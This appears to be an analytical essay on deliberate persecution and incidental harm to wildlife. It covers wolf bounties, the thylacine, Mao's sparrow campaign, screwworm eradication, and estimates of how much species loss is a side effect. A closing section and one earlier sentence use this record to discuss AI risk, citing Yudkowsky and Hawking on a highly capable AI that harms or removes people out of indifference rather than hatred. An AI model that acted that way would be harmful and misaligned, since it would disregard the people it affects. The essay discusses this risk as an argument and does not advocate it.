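The percentage is low partly because it is a share of all 16,967 living birds and mammals, most of which are in no danger. The 518 species are a third of the 1,558 that the program searched. The program also could not count the many cases where assessors wrote that people trap or collect a species but did not give the purpose. It did not count a species as clearly harmed if the text mentioned a use alongside the threats but did not blame it for the decline, as happened with food for 114 birds and 159 mammals. The figure is therefore a minimum. It is much higher in the threat codes, which do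 not require assessors to name a purpose. They list intentional use as a threat to 28 to 29 per cent of threatened and near-threatened species.

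## Species that people set out to wipe out

Whalers and pigeon hunters would have welcomed more animals, but farmers who poison wolves want fewer of them, or none. Governments have often organised and paid for killing intended to reduce or eliminate a species. It has wiped out few species, but it has removed some large predators from most of their former range.

### Wolves in the United States

Massachusetts and Virginia began paying bounties for dead wolves in the early 1630s, and twenty states still had such laws in 1970. *Property in Wolves* (Whiteley 2023) covers the bounties across those three centuries. A hunter typically brought a scalp to a county official, swore where the wolf had died, and collected a fixed sum.

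In Montana, people first killed wolves in large numbers for their fur. Hunters took an estimated 34,000 wolves in northern Montana and southern Alberta between 1871 and 1875 and sold the fur as clothing trim, according to Montana History Revealed's *EXTRA! Montana Newspapers Stories 1864-1922* (2017). As cattle ranching grew, the territory introduced a bounty of $1 per wolfskin in 1883, and by the end of the decade ranchers wanted every wolf dead. Government-paid hunters achieved this in the 1920s. By 1970 wolves had disappeared from almost all of the 48 contiguous states outside northern Minnesota.

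The salaries mattered because a bounty works badly once wolves are rare. Each remaining wolf takes too long to find, which is also why open-access hunting tends to spare the last deer. A salaried hunter is paid the same however few wolves are left. Legislators also worried that some bounty hunters would leave breeding wolves alive to keep collecting bounties.

A bounty hunter may have wanted plenty of wolves. The killing still counts as hostile, because the legislature that paid for it wanted none.

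Deliberate killing was probably the main cause of the wolf's disappearance, though settlers had also killed most of the bison and many of the deer that wolves ate. Wolves have spread widely in the United States and Europe in recent decades. Mech notes in *Where can wolves live and how can we live with them?* that they readily recolonise places where people allow them.

### The thylacine and the Guadalupe caracara

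The thylacine was a striped, dog-like marsupial that survived only in Tasmania by the time Europeans settled there in 1803. Farm owners were pooling money for bounties by 1830. From 1888 to 1909, the Tasmanian government paid £1 for each adult and 10 shillings for each young animal, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine*. The museum estimates that people killed at least 3,500 thylacines between 1830 and the 1920s. The government paid 2,184 bounties, and Prowse and colleagues (2013) note that the number killed under the scheme could be up to twice that. The government paid only one bounty in the scheme's last year. The thylacine gained full legal protection on 10 July 1936, 59 days before the last known one died in a zoo, according to the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon*.

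Farmers blamed thylacines for killing sheep, but feral dogs and bad management caused most of the losses. Wool prices fell in the 1880s, and many sheep ventures failed. According to Times Higher Education, the rural lobby then pushed the thylacine bounty through parliament despite all the available statistics on sheep farming. Fur trappers killed thylacines too, because the animals ate possums and wallabies caught in the trappers' snares.

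The thylacine historian Robert Paddle argues in *The thylacine's last straw* that an epidemic contributed to the extinction. Prowse and colleagues tested whether disease was necessary by modelling the combined effects of bounty hunting, habitat clearing, and the loss of kangaroos and wallabies, which people hunted and which competed with millions of sheep for grass. Scientific American reported that these pressures alone could have made the population crash, though disease may still have killed thylacines too. The result also doesn't mean the bounty alone caused the extinction, because the model includes the loss of habitat and prey, which was a side effect of farming and of hunting other animals.

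The Guadalupe caracara, a large bird of prey, lived only on the Mexican island of Guadalupe in the Pacific. Goat herders shot and poisoned it in the nineteenth century because they believed it killed young goats. The introduced goats were also eating most of the island's vegetation. In December 1900 the collector Rollo Beck met a group of eleven caracaras and shot nine, thinking the species was still common. Nobody has reliably recorded one since the early 1900s. Herders had reduced the species to a remnant out of hostility, but Beck, who killed the birds for specimens, may have finished it off.

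### Sparrows in China

In 1955 Mao Zedong was preparing a long-term plan for Chinese agriculture when farmers told him that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed.

Biologists objected that sparrows also eat insects, which make up as much as 70 to 80 per cent of a fledgling's diet. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import the birds. Mao went ahead, and from 1958 millions of state employees and volunteers tore down nests, smashed eggs and shot birds with slingshots. Crowds banged pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until the birds died of exhaustion. When some sparrows took refuge in the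 Polish embassy in Beijing, the staff refused to let anyone in to scare them off, so people surrounded the building and drummed for two days.

China's Four Pests campaign killed about two billion sparrows in two years and left almost none in most of the country. Insects then stripped trees in major cities and spread through the fields. In March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though the evidence for the purchase is thin.

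Frank and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing counties with better and worse sparrow habitat before and after the killing, much as Frank and Sudarshan did for India's vultures. Harvests in the two kinds of county had not differed systematically before 1958. Afterwards, for each standard deviation of extra habitat suitability, rice yields fell 5.3 per cent more and wheat yields 8.7 per cent more. Officials made things worse by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most birds, apparently because they expected bumper harvests there. Frank and colleagues attribute to the campaign nearly two million of the 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

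The campaign against sparrows coincided with the Great Leap Forward, which disrupted farming everywhere, so the estimate has to separate the effects of the two. The results held after allowing for local differences in steel production, mechanisation and grain quotas. Yields of sweet potatoes, which grow underground, rose in the counties best suited to sparrows. This fits the explanation that insects damaged rice and wheat, though it probably also reflects farmers switching crops.

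### Hatred or protection of property

Whiteley examined the bounty laws for wolves and found that when early lawmakers gave a reason, it was to protect livestock, especially sheep. Virginia's lawmakers complained in 1720 that wolves obstructed the raising of cattle, sheep and hogs. Historians often explain the killing of wolves by an irrational fear that European settlers brought with them, along with tales such as Little Red Riding Hood, but the colonial laws did not mention attacks on people. Protecting game for hunters became a second reason only in the twentieth century, after farms had replaced much of the habitat and wild game had become scarcer.

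A legislature's stated reason may be a pretext, and Whiteley accepts that old enmity toward wolves could have led lawmakers to exaggerate the threat to sheep. States also used bounties to encourage other industries, such as silk, but those usually expired within a few years, while the wolf bounties lasted for centuries. Whiteley attributes this preference for livestock partly to culture.

In the other campaigns too, people killed to protect something they owned. The Guadalupe herders were defending their goats. One Chinese poem called sparrows "criminals for thousands of years", but Mao had listed them as pests to protect grain. That logic was not irrational on its face, according to the development economics site VoxDev, since sparrows do eat grain. The people who killed thylacines wanted to save sheep, although they were mostly wrong about what was killing the sheep.

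Most large-scale campaigns have been meant to protect livestock, crops or game, and an agent that felt no hatred, including an AI, could remove a rival for the same reason. Fear and superstition motivate some killing. *Persecution*, a chapter of Wilson and Primack's textbook on LibreTexts, mentions people who kill snakes and spiders to avoid bites, and moles, chameleons and owls because they supposedly bring bad luck.

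### Persecution today

Published analyses of the Red List seldom total hostile killing (code 5.1.3) separately, because they usually combine all hunting and trapping, as Harfoot and colleagues did in their maps. The code covers everything from occasional revenge killings to organised culls.

Mauritius killed more than 38,000 flying foxes, a kind of fruit bat, in 2015 and 2016 because they ate farmers' lychees and mangoes. The culls were serious enough that IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2018. Florens and Baider (2019) found that the culls had not increased fruit growers' profits.

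In the United States, the main federal body that kills problem animals is Wildlife Services, part of the agriculture department's animal and plant health agency, APHIS. It dates from the 1930s, when Congress gave the government broad authority to kill wildlife at landowners' request, according to the radio station WYSU (2024). In the 2025 fiscal year, the latest covered by APHIS figures, staff dealt with about 28.1 million animals, scaring off 25.2 million and killing 2.83 million. Invasive species made up 86.7 per cent of the animals killed.

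The remaining 375,616 were native animals, including 61,266 coyotes, 23,421 beavers, 324 grey wolves and 164 mountain lions, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025* (2026). "We were the hired gun of the livestock industry," former trapper Carter Niemeyer told Torella (2025) in *The US government's war on wildlife explained in 3 charts*. But Wildlife Services spent 33 per cent of its budget protecting agriculture and 37 per cent on human health and safety, which includes keeping birds away from aircraft. It spent another 15 per cent each on property and on natural resources, including endangered species. These budget shares don't show how many animals died for each purpose.

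People now kill wolves to control individual animals, but the reasons are familiar. Wallace (2026) reports in *USDA approves western Washington wolf removals* that in December 2026 Wildlife Services approved a plan to kill federally protected wolves in western Washington that have grown used to people or threaten safety, property or livestock. Bolster and Aldhous (2026) report in *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* that ranchers support ending federal protection for wolves altogether, although the data show that wolves kill few cattle.

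### Deaths that nobody intended

Attempts to kill one species can also kill others, especially when people use poison, because a poisoned carcass kills whatever eats it. A study in Namibia, cited by LibreTexts, estimated that farmers' poison killed about 100 other animals for each one they targeted. These included bat-eared foxes and aardwolves, which eat mainly insects and are no danger to cattle. In Botswana in June 2019, 537 vultures died after feeding on three poisoned elephants.

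At a ratio of 100 to one, hostile killing causes far more unintended deaths than intended ones. A campaign against jackals could even endanger a rare vulture more than it endangers the jackals, since vultures gather from long distances at a single carcass.

Trained staff using selective methods do much better. Wildlife Services reported just over 2,450 unintended deaths in 2025, fewer than one in a thousand of the deaths it caused. In 2024 its cyanide devices, which squirt poison into the mouth of an animal that pulls at the bait, killed 4,617 target animals and 47 others, according to Predator Defense's *2024 USDA Wildlife Services M-44 Kills*. The agency used them much less in 2025, when they killed 202 animals. But even a low error rate can matter for a rare species. The unintended deaths in 2025 included 518 river otters and two endangered wolves that agents shot by mistake in Oregon.

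### Why some species survive

A species' breeding rate largely determines how much killing it can withstand. Suppose a sparse population can multiply by λ in a year, and people then kill a share h of it. The population avoids shrinking only if λ(1 − h) is at least 1, so the largest share it can lose is:

h = 1 − 1/λ

In good conditions, a wolf population can grow by about 40 per cent a year, so it can lose about 29 per cent of its animals each year without shrinking. A rat population that can grow tenfold in a year can lose 90 per cent.

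Coyotes, like rats, have withstood efforts to wipe them out better than wolves have. When people kill many coyotes, more of the surviving females breed and they have larger litters. Connolly and Longhurst (1975) calculated that a coyote population could survive losing about 70 per cent of its members every year. Whiteley notes that many states paid bounties for coyotes as well as wolves, yet coyotes may have extended their range in the same period. The campaign against wolves probably helped, because wolves kill coyotes and compete with them. Utah still pays $100 for each coyote killed in mule deer habitat, according to the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' *Utah's Predator Control Program Summary*.

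Survival depends just as much on refuges. Wolves survived in Canada and Alaska and could walk back into areas where they had been killed off, and the tree sparrow lived from western Europe to Japan. The thylacine and the Guadalupe caracara lived only on their islands, so they had no population elsewhere to recover from.

To wipe out a species, people also have to keep killing when few animals are left and the original problem has almost gone. China stopped its campaign against sparrows after two years, whereas American governments paid hunters to pursue the last wolves. Whether people keep paying depends on what they value, and Musiani and Paquet (2004) conclude in *The Practices of Wolf Persecution, Protection, and Restoration* that such values ultimately determine whether wolves survive.

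### Eradication that people defend

Few people regret the end of smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. From 1967, World Health Organization teams traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. The virus was an unusually easy target because it infected only humans and its rash made cases easy to find. A global campaign against malaria, by contrast, ended in 1969 without success, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. The Red List does not cover viruses, so its totals do not include smallpox.

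The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wild mammals and sometimes people. Governments eliminated it from North America and, for a time, Central America by releasing vast numbers of males sterilised with radiation, so that females that mated with them had no young.

Releasing sterile males becomes more effective as screwworms get rarer, because sterile males make up a growing share of the males. Trapping wolves becomes harder as they get rarer, because each remaining wolf takes more searching to find. Suppose an area has a million wild female screwworms and a million wild males, and each female mates once and leaves five daughters if her mate is fertile. If nine million sterile males are released, only one female in ten finds a fertile mate, so the next generation has 500,000 females. With another nine million sterile males released in each generation,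 the number of females falls to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, then none. Screwworms survived in South America, and have since spread back into Central America and Mexico.

On islands, conservationists kill rats to save the birds whose eggs and chicks the rats eat. Spatz and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates on 998 islands, and 88 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The poison can kill birds too. After a helicopter drop of bait on Rat Island, Alaska, in 2008, surveyors found more than 400 dead birds, including 46 bald eagles. But the rats were gone, and seabirds began nesting there again. The bait had to be used only once, unlike the farmers' poison in Namibia.

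### The debate over deliberate extinction

Eradicating rats from an island leaves plenty of rats elsewhere, but genetic techniques could now make it possible to eliminate an entire species. Ethicists, conservation biologists and other researchers discussed whether anyone should do this, and considered three cases, in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, May 2025).

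The screwworm is the strongest candidate for deliberate extinction. Scientists have engineered a strain whose females die unless they receive an antibiotic, so breeders can release only males. A gene drive, a modification that passes to nearly all offspring instead of the usual half, could go further by spreading the lethal trait through the wild population. Most of the group found the case for eliminating the species compelling, because the larvae cause great suffering and the recent resurgence suggests that local eradication may not last. However, the fly might have value simply as a species, or might limit deer numbers. Its removal from North America had no known serious ecological effects, but its ecological role is not well studied.

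The *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes that carry malaria do far more harm to people, causing more than half a million deaths a year. But the group saw no need to decide in favour of extinction, because ending malaria requires eliminating only the parasite. Vaccines, bed nets and temporary local reductions in mosquitoes might achieve that.

Using a gene drive instead of poison against rats and mice on islands would spare other animals from being poisoned. But a single modified rat that escaped on a ship might spread the drive around the world. Kaebnick and colleagues reject using the drive if there is more than a negligible risk of global extinction, and say no other commentators disagree.

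One objection is that people may be judging species by how much they dislike them. Conservationists often hold that all species have equal intrinsic value, yet few would defend a flesh-eating fly as they would a rat. Kaebnick and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and also ask why people are more troubled by modifying genes directly than by sterilising flies with radiation, which scrambles the genes and met little public opposition. They conclude that a species' value is high but not absolute, so deliberate extinction might be acceptable in extremely rare cases.

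That position gives little support to people who would let a species die out for economic reasons. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* makes this point about the "God Squad", the American committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act.

Kaebnick and colleagues would normally give the most say to the people who live with a species, particularly Indigenous peoples, and they warn against letting rich countries dominate decisions about poorer ones. Full extinction complicates this because people far away also claim a stake in which species survive. They leave open what should happen if South American ranchers want the screwworm gone and a distant public objects.

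## What share of the harm is a side effect

The campaigns against wolves and sparrows are well recorded because governments paid for them, but good records don't show that they caused a large part of the damage. Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of either the side-effect share or the non-hostile share. The ranges below are rough judgements, not statistical confidence intervals. They combine counts that researchers made for other purposes with assumptions about what those counts leave out.

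| What is counted | Side-effect share | Non-hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions since 1500 | 75–90% | 97–99% |
| Threatened species | 65–90% | 95–99% |
| Population declines since about 1970 | 50–85% | Probably above 95% |
| Individual wild vertebrates killed | 10–30% | About 99% |
| Individual wild animals, including insects | Unknown | Unknown, possibly below half |

Hostile killing is a small part of the harm unless insects are counted individually. The share that is a side effect varies much more with the unit used to measure harm, mainly because of fishing.

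### Threatened species

The best evidence on motive is *Prevalence of sustainable and unsustainable use of wild species* (Marsh, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021). It covers 13 groups, such as birds, corals and conifers, in which IUCN had assessed more than 80 per cent of the species. In less complete groups, assessors may have started with species that were already in trouble or in trade, which would distort any count of causes.

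The 13 groups contained 9,753 species that were threatened or Near Threatened, the category just below Vulnerable. Intentional use had a medium or high impact on the extinction risk of 2,752 of them, and possibly of another 96 for which the recorded motive is unclear. That is 28 to 29 per cent, so intentional use was not a major threat to about 71 per cent of the species.

Some of that 71 per cent may be species that people persecute. Marsh and colleagues set out to count use, and *Prevalence of traded bird species in key biodiversity areas*, which follows their approach, excludes the codes for persecution and unintentional harm. If Marsh and colleagues did the same, the 71 per cent includes persecuted species that nobody uses, and these need to be subtracted to estimate the share harmed as a side effect.

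No total for persecution has been published, so the correction rests on a guess. Assessors can record persecution of both land and water animals, but the most likely targets in the remainder are its 976 mammals, 2,097 birds and 117 reptiles, since people rarely persecute frogs. If persecution were a major threat to one in ten of the mammals and reptiles and one in twenty of the birds, it would affect about 215 species, or 2 per cent of the 9,753. Doubling the guess gives 4 per cent. Subtracting up to five percentage points leaves 66 to 72 per cent of species for which neither use nor persecution is a major threat.

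For mammals, someone could replace the guess with a count, because the data behind *Diel niche variation in mammalian declines in the Anthropocene* separate harvesting from conflict between people and wildlife.

The overall figure also depends on which groups are in the sample:

| Group | Threatened and Near Threatened species | Share for which intentional use is a major threat |
|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 2,577 | 8% |
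| Crustaceans | 552 | 11–13% |
| Birds | 2,503 | 16% |
| Conifers | 304 | 35–41% |
| Mammals | 1,591 | 39% |
| Flowering plants (selected families, such as cacti) | 791 | 39–46% |
| Bony fishes (selected families) | 257 | 52–54% |
| Cycads | 255 | 58–60% |
| Sharks, rays and their relatives | 318 | 99% |
| Corals | 388 | 100% |

Amphibians and birds make up more than half of the species and pull the average down. If each of the 13 groups had equal weight, use would be a major threat to about 45 per cent. That weighting would be hard to defend, since seven threatened octopuses and squid would count as much as 2,577 amphibians, but it shows how much the result depends on the number of amphibians.

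*Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* (Challender, Cremona and colleagues, 2023) covered all 38,245 species then listed as threatened or Near Threatened. Of these, 14,741 (39 per cent) had a threat code for biological resource use, whether intentional or not. Even if all of that use were deliberate, the other 61 per cent would have no recorded threat from deliberate use.

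### Why other figures for exploitation are higher

The best-known figures seem to contradict this. In a 2016 count of 8,688 species, Maxwell and colleagues found that overexploitation affected 72 per cent and farming 62 per cent. Our World in Data accordingly names overexploitation and agriculture as the biggest threats to wildlife. If overexploitation always meant killing for use, little more than a quarter of threatened species would be threatened by side effects alone.

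Most of the discrepancy comes from logging, which affected more than 4,000 of the species Maxwell and colleagues studied. They counted logging as overexploitation, but the harm it does to animals that live in the trees is a side effect.

According to Marsh and colleagues, unintentional effects of logging harm about 55 per cent of threatened and Near Threatened bird species, whereas intentional use is a major threat to only 16 per cent. Counting both as overexploitation would make it look like the main threat to birds, even though nobody was trying to catch most of the affected species.

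The threat codes are supposed to separate intentional from unintentional harm, but assessors often cannot use them properly. For logging and fishing, assessors cannot record a motive without also recording the scale of the operation. An assessor who knows that a company harms frogs only as a side effect of logging, but doesn't know the scale of the operation, has to choose "motivation unknown".

In the first version of their paper, Marsh, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) found 1,519 amphibian species with logging as a threat, and for 1,187 of them the motive was "unknown". They excluded these cases because logging doesn't target amphibians. Counting them as possible use would raise the number of amphibian species apparently threatened by use from 195 to more than 1,100, and could add up to 12 percentage points to the total for all 13 groups.

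Another set of Red List codes records how a threat does its damage, such as by degrading an ecosystem or killing individuals. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* classifies a threat as habitat loss only if assessors also recorded damage to the ecosystem. The same check could separate logging that destroys a species' habitat from logging that harvests the species itself.

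Studies also differ in what they count as a threat from use. Darimont and colleagues counted use as a threat to 39 per cent of the vertebrates that people use, while Marsh and colleagues found that it threatens only 16 per cent of used species. The groups they studied overlap only partly, but Darimont and colleagues also included persecution and unintentional harm, while Marsh and colleagues left out low-impact threats.

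Marsh and colleagues' figures probably overstate the harm that intentional use does to corals. The figures include all 388 threatened and Near Threatened corals in the category of species harmed by use, because people collect them for aquariums and souvenirs. In their 2020 version, Marsh and colleagues thought collecting was probably a small threat compared with bleaching and disease. Most of the coral assessments dated from 2008, and few recorded how severe each threat was. If the corals were left out of that category, the share of species for which use is not a major threat would rise from about 71 to about 75 per cent. The figures for cone snails have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since pollution and coastal building probably harm them more than shell collectors do.

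How to classify sharks and rays is more debatable. For this group alone, Marsh and colleagues counted bycatch as intentional use, because fins and gills from accidentally caught animals often enter trade. That classification is wrong for sharks that were already dead when the crew hauled them in. Reclassifying all 314 species would add about three percentage points to the side-effect share, but the right correction is smaller.

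Hunting looks even larger on maps. Harfoot, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Using the IUCN Red List to map threats to terrestrial vertebrates*, found that hunting and trapping was the most prevalent threat to mammals across 73 per cent of the area they mapped, and to birds across 50 per cent. But the most prevalent threat may not cause most of the harm. If hunting affects 12 per cent of the mammals in a place, farming 10 per cent and logging 8 per cent, hunting is the most prevalent threat, but farming and logging, which do their harm as a side effect, together make up 60 per cent of the cases. The hunting category on these maps also includes persecution and animals caught in traps set for something else.

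A threat's prevalence is also a poor measure of its severity. Harfoot and colleagues point out that introduced species affect relatively few land vertebrates, but that the native species they affect often decline rapidly, especially on islands.

### Species with several threats

Most of these counts classify a species by whether a threat is present. That causes trouble because few threatened species have only one.

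Suppose an antelope is losing its grassland to farms, villagers hunt it for meat, and some farmers shoot it for eating their crops. An assessor gives the three threats impact scores of 40, 15 and 3, the percentages of the population that each would remove over ten years. Farming then accounts for 40 of the 58 points, or 69 per cent of the harm, hunting for 26 per cent and persecution for 5 per cent. Counting the three threats equally would give each a third, which would overstate the share from hostile killing more than sixfold and understate the side-effect share by more than half.

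A yes-or-no count of species threatened by use has the opposite bias on hostility and an even larger bias on side effects. It would put the antelope entirely in the use category and add nothing to the side-effect share, even though farming does more than two-thirds of the damage to the antelope.

Adding scores is a simplification, because an antelope that starves cannot also be shot. If each threat acts on the animals that the others leave alive, the shares become 73, 23 and 4 per cent. This change is small compared with the difference between weighting the threats and counting them.

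Weighting all 9,753 species this way would be the right method, but too much of the data is missing. IUCN makes it optional to record the scope and severity of threats, and assessors often leave both blank. Marsh and colleagues had to modify the scoring system to exclude threats unlikely to be major.

Side effects must cause some of the harm to the 28 or 29 per cent of species that people use, as well as the harm to the 66 to 72 per cent without a major threat from use or persecution. If they cause between a quarter and three-quarters of the harm to the used species, they add 7 to 21 points, which gives a crude estimate of 73 to 93 per cent for the side-effect share.

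Some errors have the opposite effect. Marsh and colleagues warn that assessors may not know about every use of a species, particularly traditional and Indigenous uses. Low-impact hunting also does some harm that is left out of the count. A range of 65 to 90 per cent allows for these gaps.

The non-hostile share is less sensitive to such choices. Even if persecution were a major threat to 5 or 6 per cent of species, it would usually be one of several threats, so its share of the total harm would be smaller. A share between 1 and 5 per cent seems plausible. Insects that farmers poison could add a little, but few of them are listed as threatened.

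### Recorded extinctions

The largest recent analysis of extinct species is by Kristen Saban and John Wiens, who studied 912 plants and animals lost over the past 500 years. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that introduced species were the most frequent cause on islands and habitat loss the most important on continents. According to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025), nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and exploitation played a smaller part than introduced species or habitat loss.

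According to Marsh and colleagues, assessors recorded intentional use as a cause for at least 102 (12 per cent) of the Red List species that have died out since 1500. Hinsley and colleagues' survey of trade has a similar total, 119 losses without the cichlids, but it also includes subspecies and species that survive in captivity.

The remaining 88 per cent is probably a slight overestimate of the share of species lost without people using them. For many species that vanished centuries ago, the only evidence is a few bones or a sailor's diary. According to the Catalan research institute CREAF (2026), the Indian Ocean island of Rodrigues has lost all its native reptile species. These included giant tortoises that ships carried away for food. Rats and cats reached such islands at about the same time as the ships, so it is often impossible to separate their effect from that of hunting.

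Overexploitation also matters more for some groups than for others. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* lists overexploitation, introduced species and habitat loss as the three major causes of bird extinctions, and finds that they often acted together. Snails and slugs, which people seldom hunt, make up 28 per cent of extinct species but only 12 per cent of extinct genera (groups of related species). Birds make up 17 per cent of extinct species but 36 per cent of extinct genera, and mammals make up 9 per cent and 21 per cent, as Wiens and Saban (2025) show in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. Hunting therefore probably accounts for a larger share of lost genera than of lost species.

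Assessors recorded use as contributing to 12 per cent of extinctions. If that is right, and side effects also did some of the harm to those species, the side-effect share of the harm would be about 90 per cent. If use contributed to twice as many extinctions, or 24 per cent, the side-effect share would be about 75 per cent after a small deduction for hostile killing.

All this depends on counting the harm done by introduced animals as a side effect of human activity. People brought rats to islands by accident and goats on purpose, but they didn't want the native species to disappear in either case. A reader might still object that the introduced animals caused the harm, not people.

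The objection has little effect on the numbers. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists introduced species as a cause of extinction for 261 of 782 animals and 39 of 153 plants, or 300 of 935 species. (The Wildlife Society's *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries* gives the total as 953, apparently by swapping two digits.) Introduced species were the only cause for 126 of the 300 (42 per cent). Leaving out those 126 would raise the proportion of extinctions involving use only from about 11 to about 13 per cent. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how much introduced species contribute to extinctions. If they caused fewer than listed, other side effects would account for most of the difference.

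Hostile killing accounts for very few extinctions. Besides the thylacine and the Guadalupe caracara, the most likely cases are the Falkland Islands wolf, which sheep farmers poisoned, and the Carolina parakeet, which fruit growers shot as a pest, though traders also wanted its feathers. Even 25 such species would be less than 3 per cent of the 912.

People can also accidentally wipe out a species they hate. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust stripped farms across the western United States in the 1870s, and states paid bounties for its eggs. Nobody has found a living one since 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood concluded that settlers had unknowingly destroyed it, mainly by farming the river valleys where it bred.

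Saban and Wiens warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones, because most of the lost species were island animals wiped out by introduced species, while most threatened species today live on continents and face habitat destruction. The warning matters less for the question of motive, because ships that spread rats and farms that replace forests both harm wildlife as a side effect. The kind of harm has therefore changed more than the share that is a side effect. Extinctions from overharvesting have also declined, which suggests that overharvesting will cause a smaller share of losses in the next century than it did over the last five.

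Starting the count earlier would instead give killing for use a much larger share, at least among big animals. Hunters wiped out the moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, before 1500, and may have done the same to many large mammals at the end of the last ice age.

### Declining populations

Threatened and extinct species are the worst cases. Many other species are declining but are not close to extinction, and people fish or hunt many of them.

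Researchers study some causes of biodiversity loss far more than others, which was the main difficulty for Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*. They screened 45,162 studies and used the 163 that compared, in the same setting, at least two of five causes: changes in land or sea use, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and introduced species. Most of the evidence concerns the period since 1970. They compared the causes in each study two at a time, so a study that ranked three causes supplied three comparisons, then scored each cause by how often it ranked higher.

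Changes in land and sea use ranked first as a cause of loss and direct exploitation second, both overall and among the studies that measured species' populations. The overall difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Pollution ranked third overall, and climate change ranked last in the population studies.

In the ocean, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. On land, changes in land use ranked significantly ahead of exploitation. In fresh water, land use ranked first and pollution second. Exploitation also ranked first in Africa and the Americas, but the differences between regions may be due to chance.

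If a ranking orders causes by the size of their harm, it limits each cause's share but does not determine it. Suppose land-use change and exploitation do equal damage and none of the other three causes does more. Exploitation then accounts for between a fifth of the total, if all five do equal damage, and half, if the other three do none.

Exploitation again covers more than killing animals for use. Jaureguiberry and colleagues include logging in it, and fishing also harms animals that nobody meant to catch. If a quarter of the damage from exploitation is incidental in this way, killing for use could account for as little as 15 per cent of the total, and the side-effect share would be between 50 and 85 per cent.

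The range is much wider at sea, where exploitation could account for anywhere from a fifth of the harm to nearly all of it. Killing for use may well cause more harm there than side effects do, since fishing for food has depleted most of the heavily fished stocks.

There are two reasons to treat these ranges with caution. First, winning a contest shows that a cause did more harm in that study, but not how much more. A cause that narrowly wins six contests out of ten and loses the other four badly will rank first while doing less damage in total. Nearly 30 per cent of the contests also went against the overall order. Second, Jaureguiberry and colleagues suspect that exploitation scores highly for populations partly because researchers monitor the species people exploit. For example, governments count cod much more carefully than small fish that nobody eats.

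The five causes have no separate category for hostile killing, so it is harder to check what share of population declines has other causes. Wolves and other large predators have lost much of their range to hostile killing, but they are a small minority of animal populations, so hostile killing probably accounts for less than 5 per cent of declines.

### Individual animals

Counting deaths gives the opposite result. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019* (2024), Alison Mood and Phil Brooke divided the reported catch of each kind of fish by its typical weight and estimated that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. Many were small species such as anchovies, which factories grind into meal and oil.

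FAO estimates that fishing crews also throw back about 11 per cent of their catch by weight. Those discards are mostly side effects. The share may be larger by number, because crews often discard fish too small to sell.

Fishing for use kills far more wild vertebrates than any other human cause. Loss, Will and Marra (2013) estimated that cats, which people introduced, kill 1.3 to 4 billion birds and 6.3 to 22.3 billion mammals a year in the United States. If cats in the rest of the world killed five times as many, the total would be under 160 billion. The 80 million or more sharks that die in fisheries each year, and the 2.8 million animals that Wildlife Services killed in 2025, are too few to affect the result.

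Side effects account for between slightly over 10 per cent and nearly 30 per cent of the deaths, depending on the estimates used. The lower result uses the high estimate of fish caught, the share of discards by weight and a low figure for deaths on land. The higher result uses the low estimate of fish caught, twice that share of discards and the high figure for deaths caused by cats. Killing for use makes up almost all of the rest. Rat poison and culls probably kill billions of animals, but that would still be under 1 per cent of the total.

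These totals leave out animals that die when people clear land, because nobody has a reliable worldwide figure. They also leave out animals that are never born because their parents had nowhere to breed. These omissions make killing for use look like a larger share of the harm than it is, since a fishing catch can be weighed, while the loss from ploughing a meadow is mostly animals that are never born.

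If insects are included, and each counts as much as a fish or a whale, hostile killing may well be the largest category of harm. The world has about 1,600 million hectares of cropland. If farmers sprayed insecticide on a quarter of it and killed one pest insect per square metre each year, they would kill four trillion a year, nearly twice the highest estimate for fish. An infested field can hold thousands of aphids per square metre. This killing is hostile because farmers spray to reduce the number of pests, but the same spray kills bees and beetles as a side effect. Nobody knows the ratio between the two, and ploughing and habitat loss kill an unknown number more.

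## Whether the wildlife record tells us anything about AI

Hostile killing probably accounts for only 1 to 5 per cent of the harm to threatened species, so most of the damage comes from people who had nothing against the animals and plants they destroyed. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect a similar danger from machines much more capable than people, and they often explain it by comparing it to how humans treat animals.

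### The indifference argument

The best-known remark about AI indifference comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described an AI that could rebuild matter molecule by molecule. He wrote that it would neither hate people nor love them, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

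In a 2015 question session on Reddit, republished by the Future of Life Institute, the physicist Stephen Hawking said the real risk from AI was competence rather than malice. He gave the example of someone who runs a hydroelectric scheme and may flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

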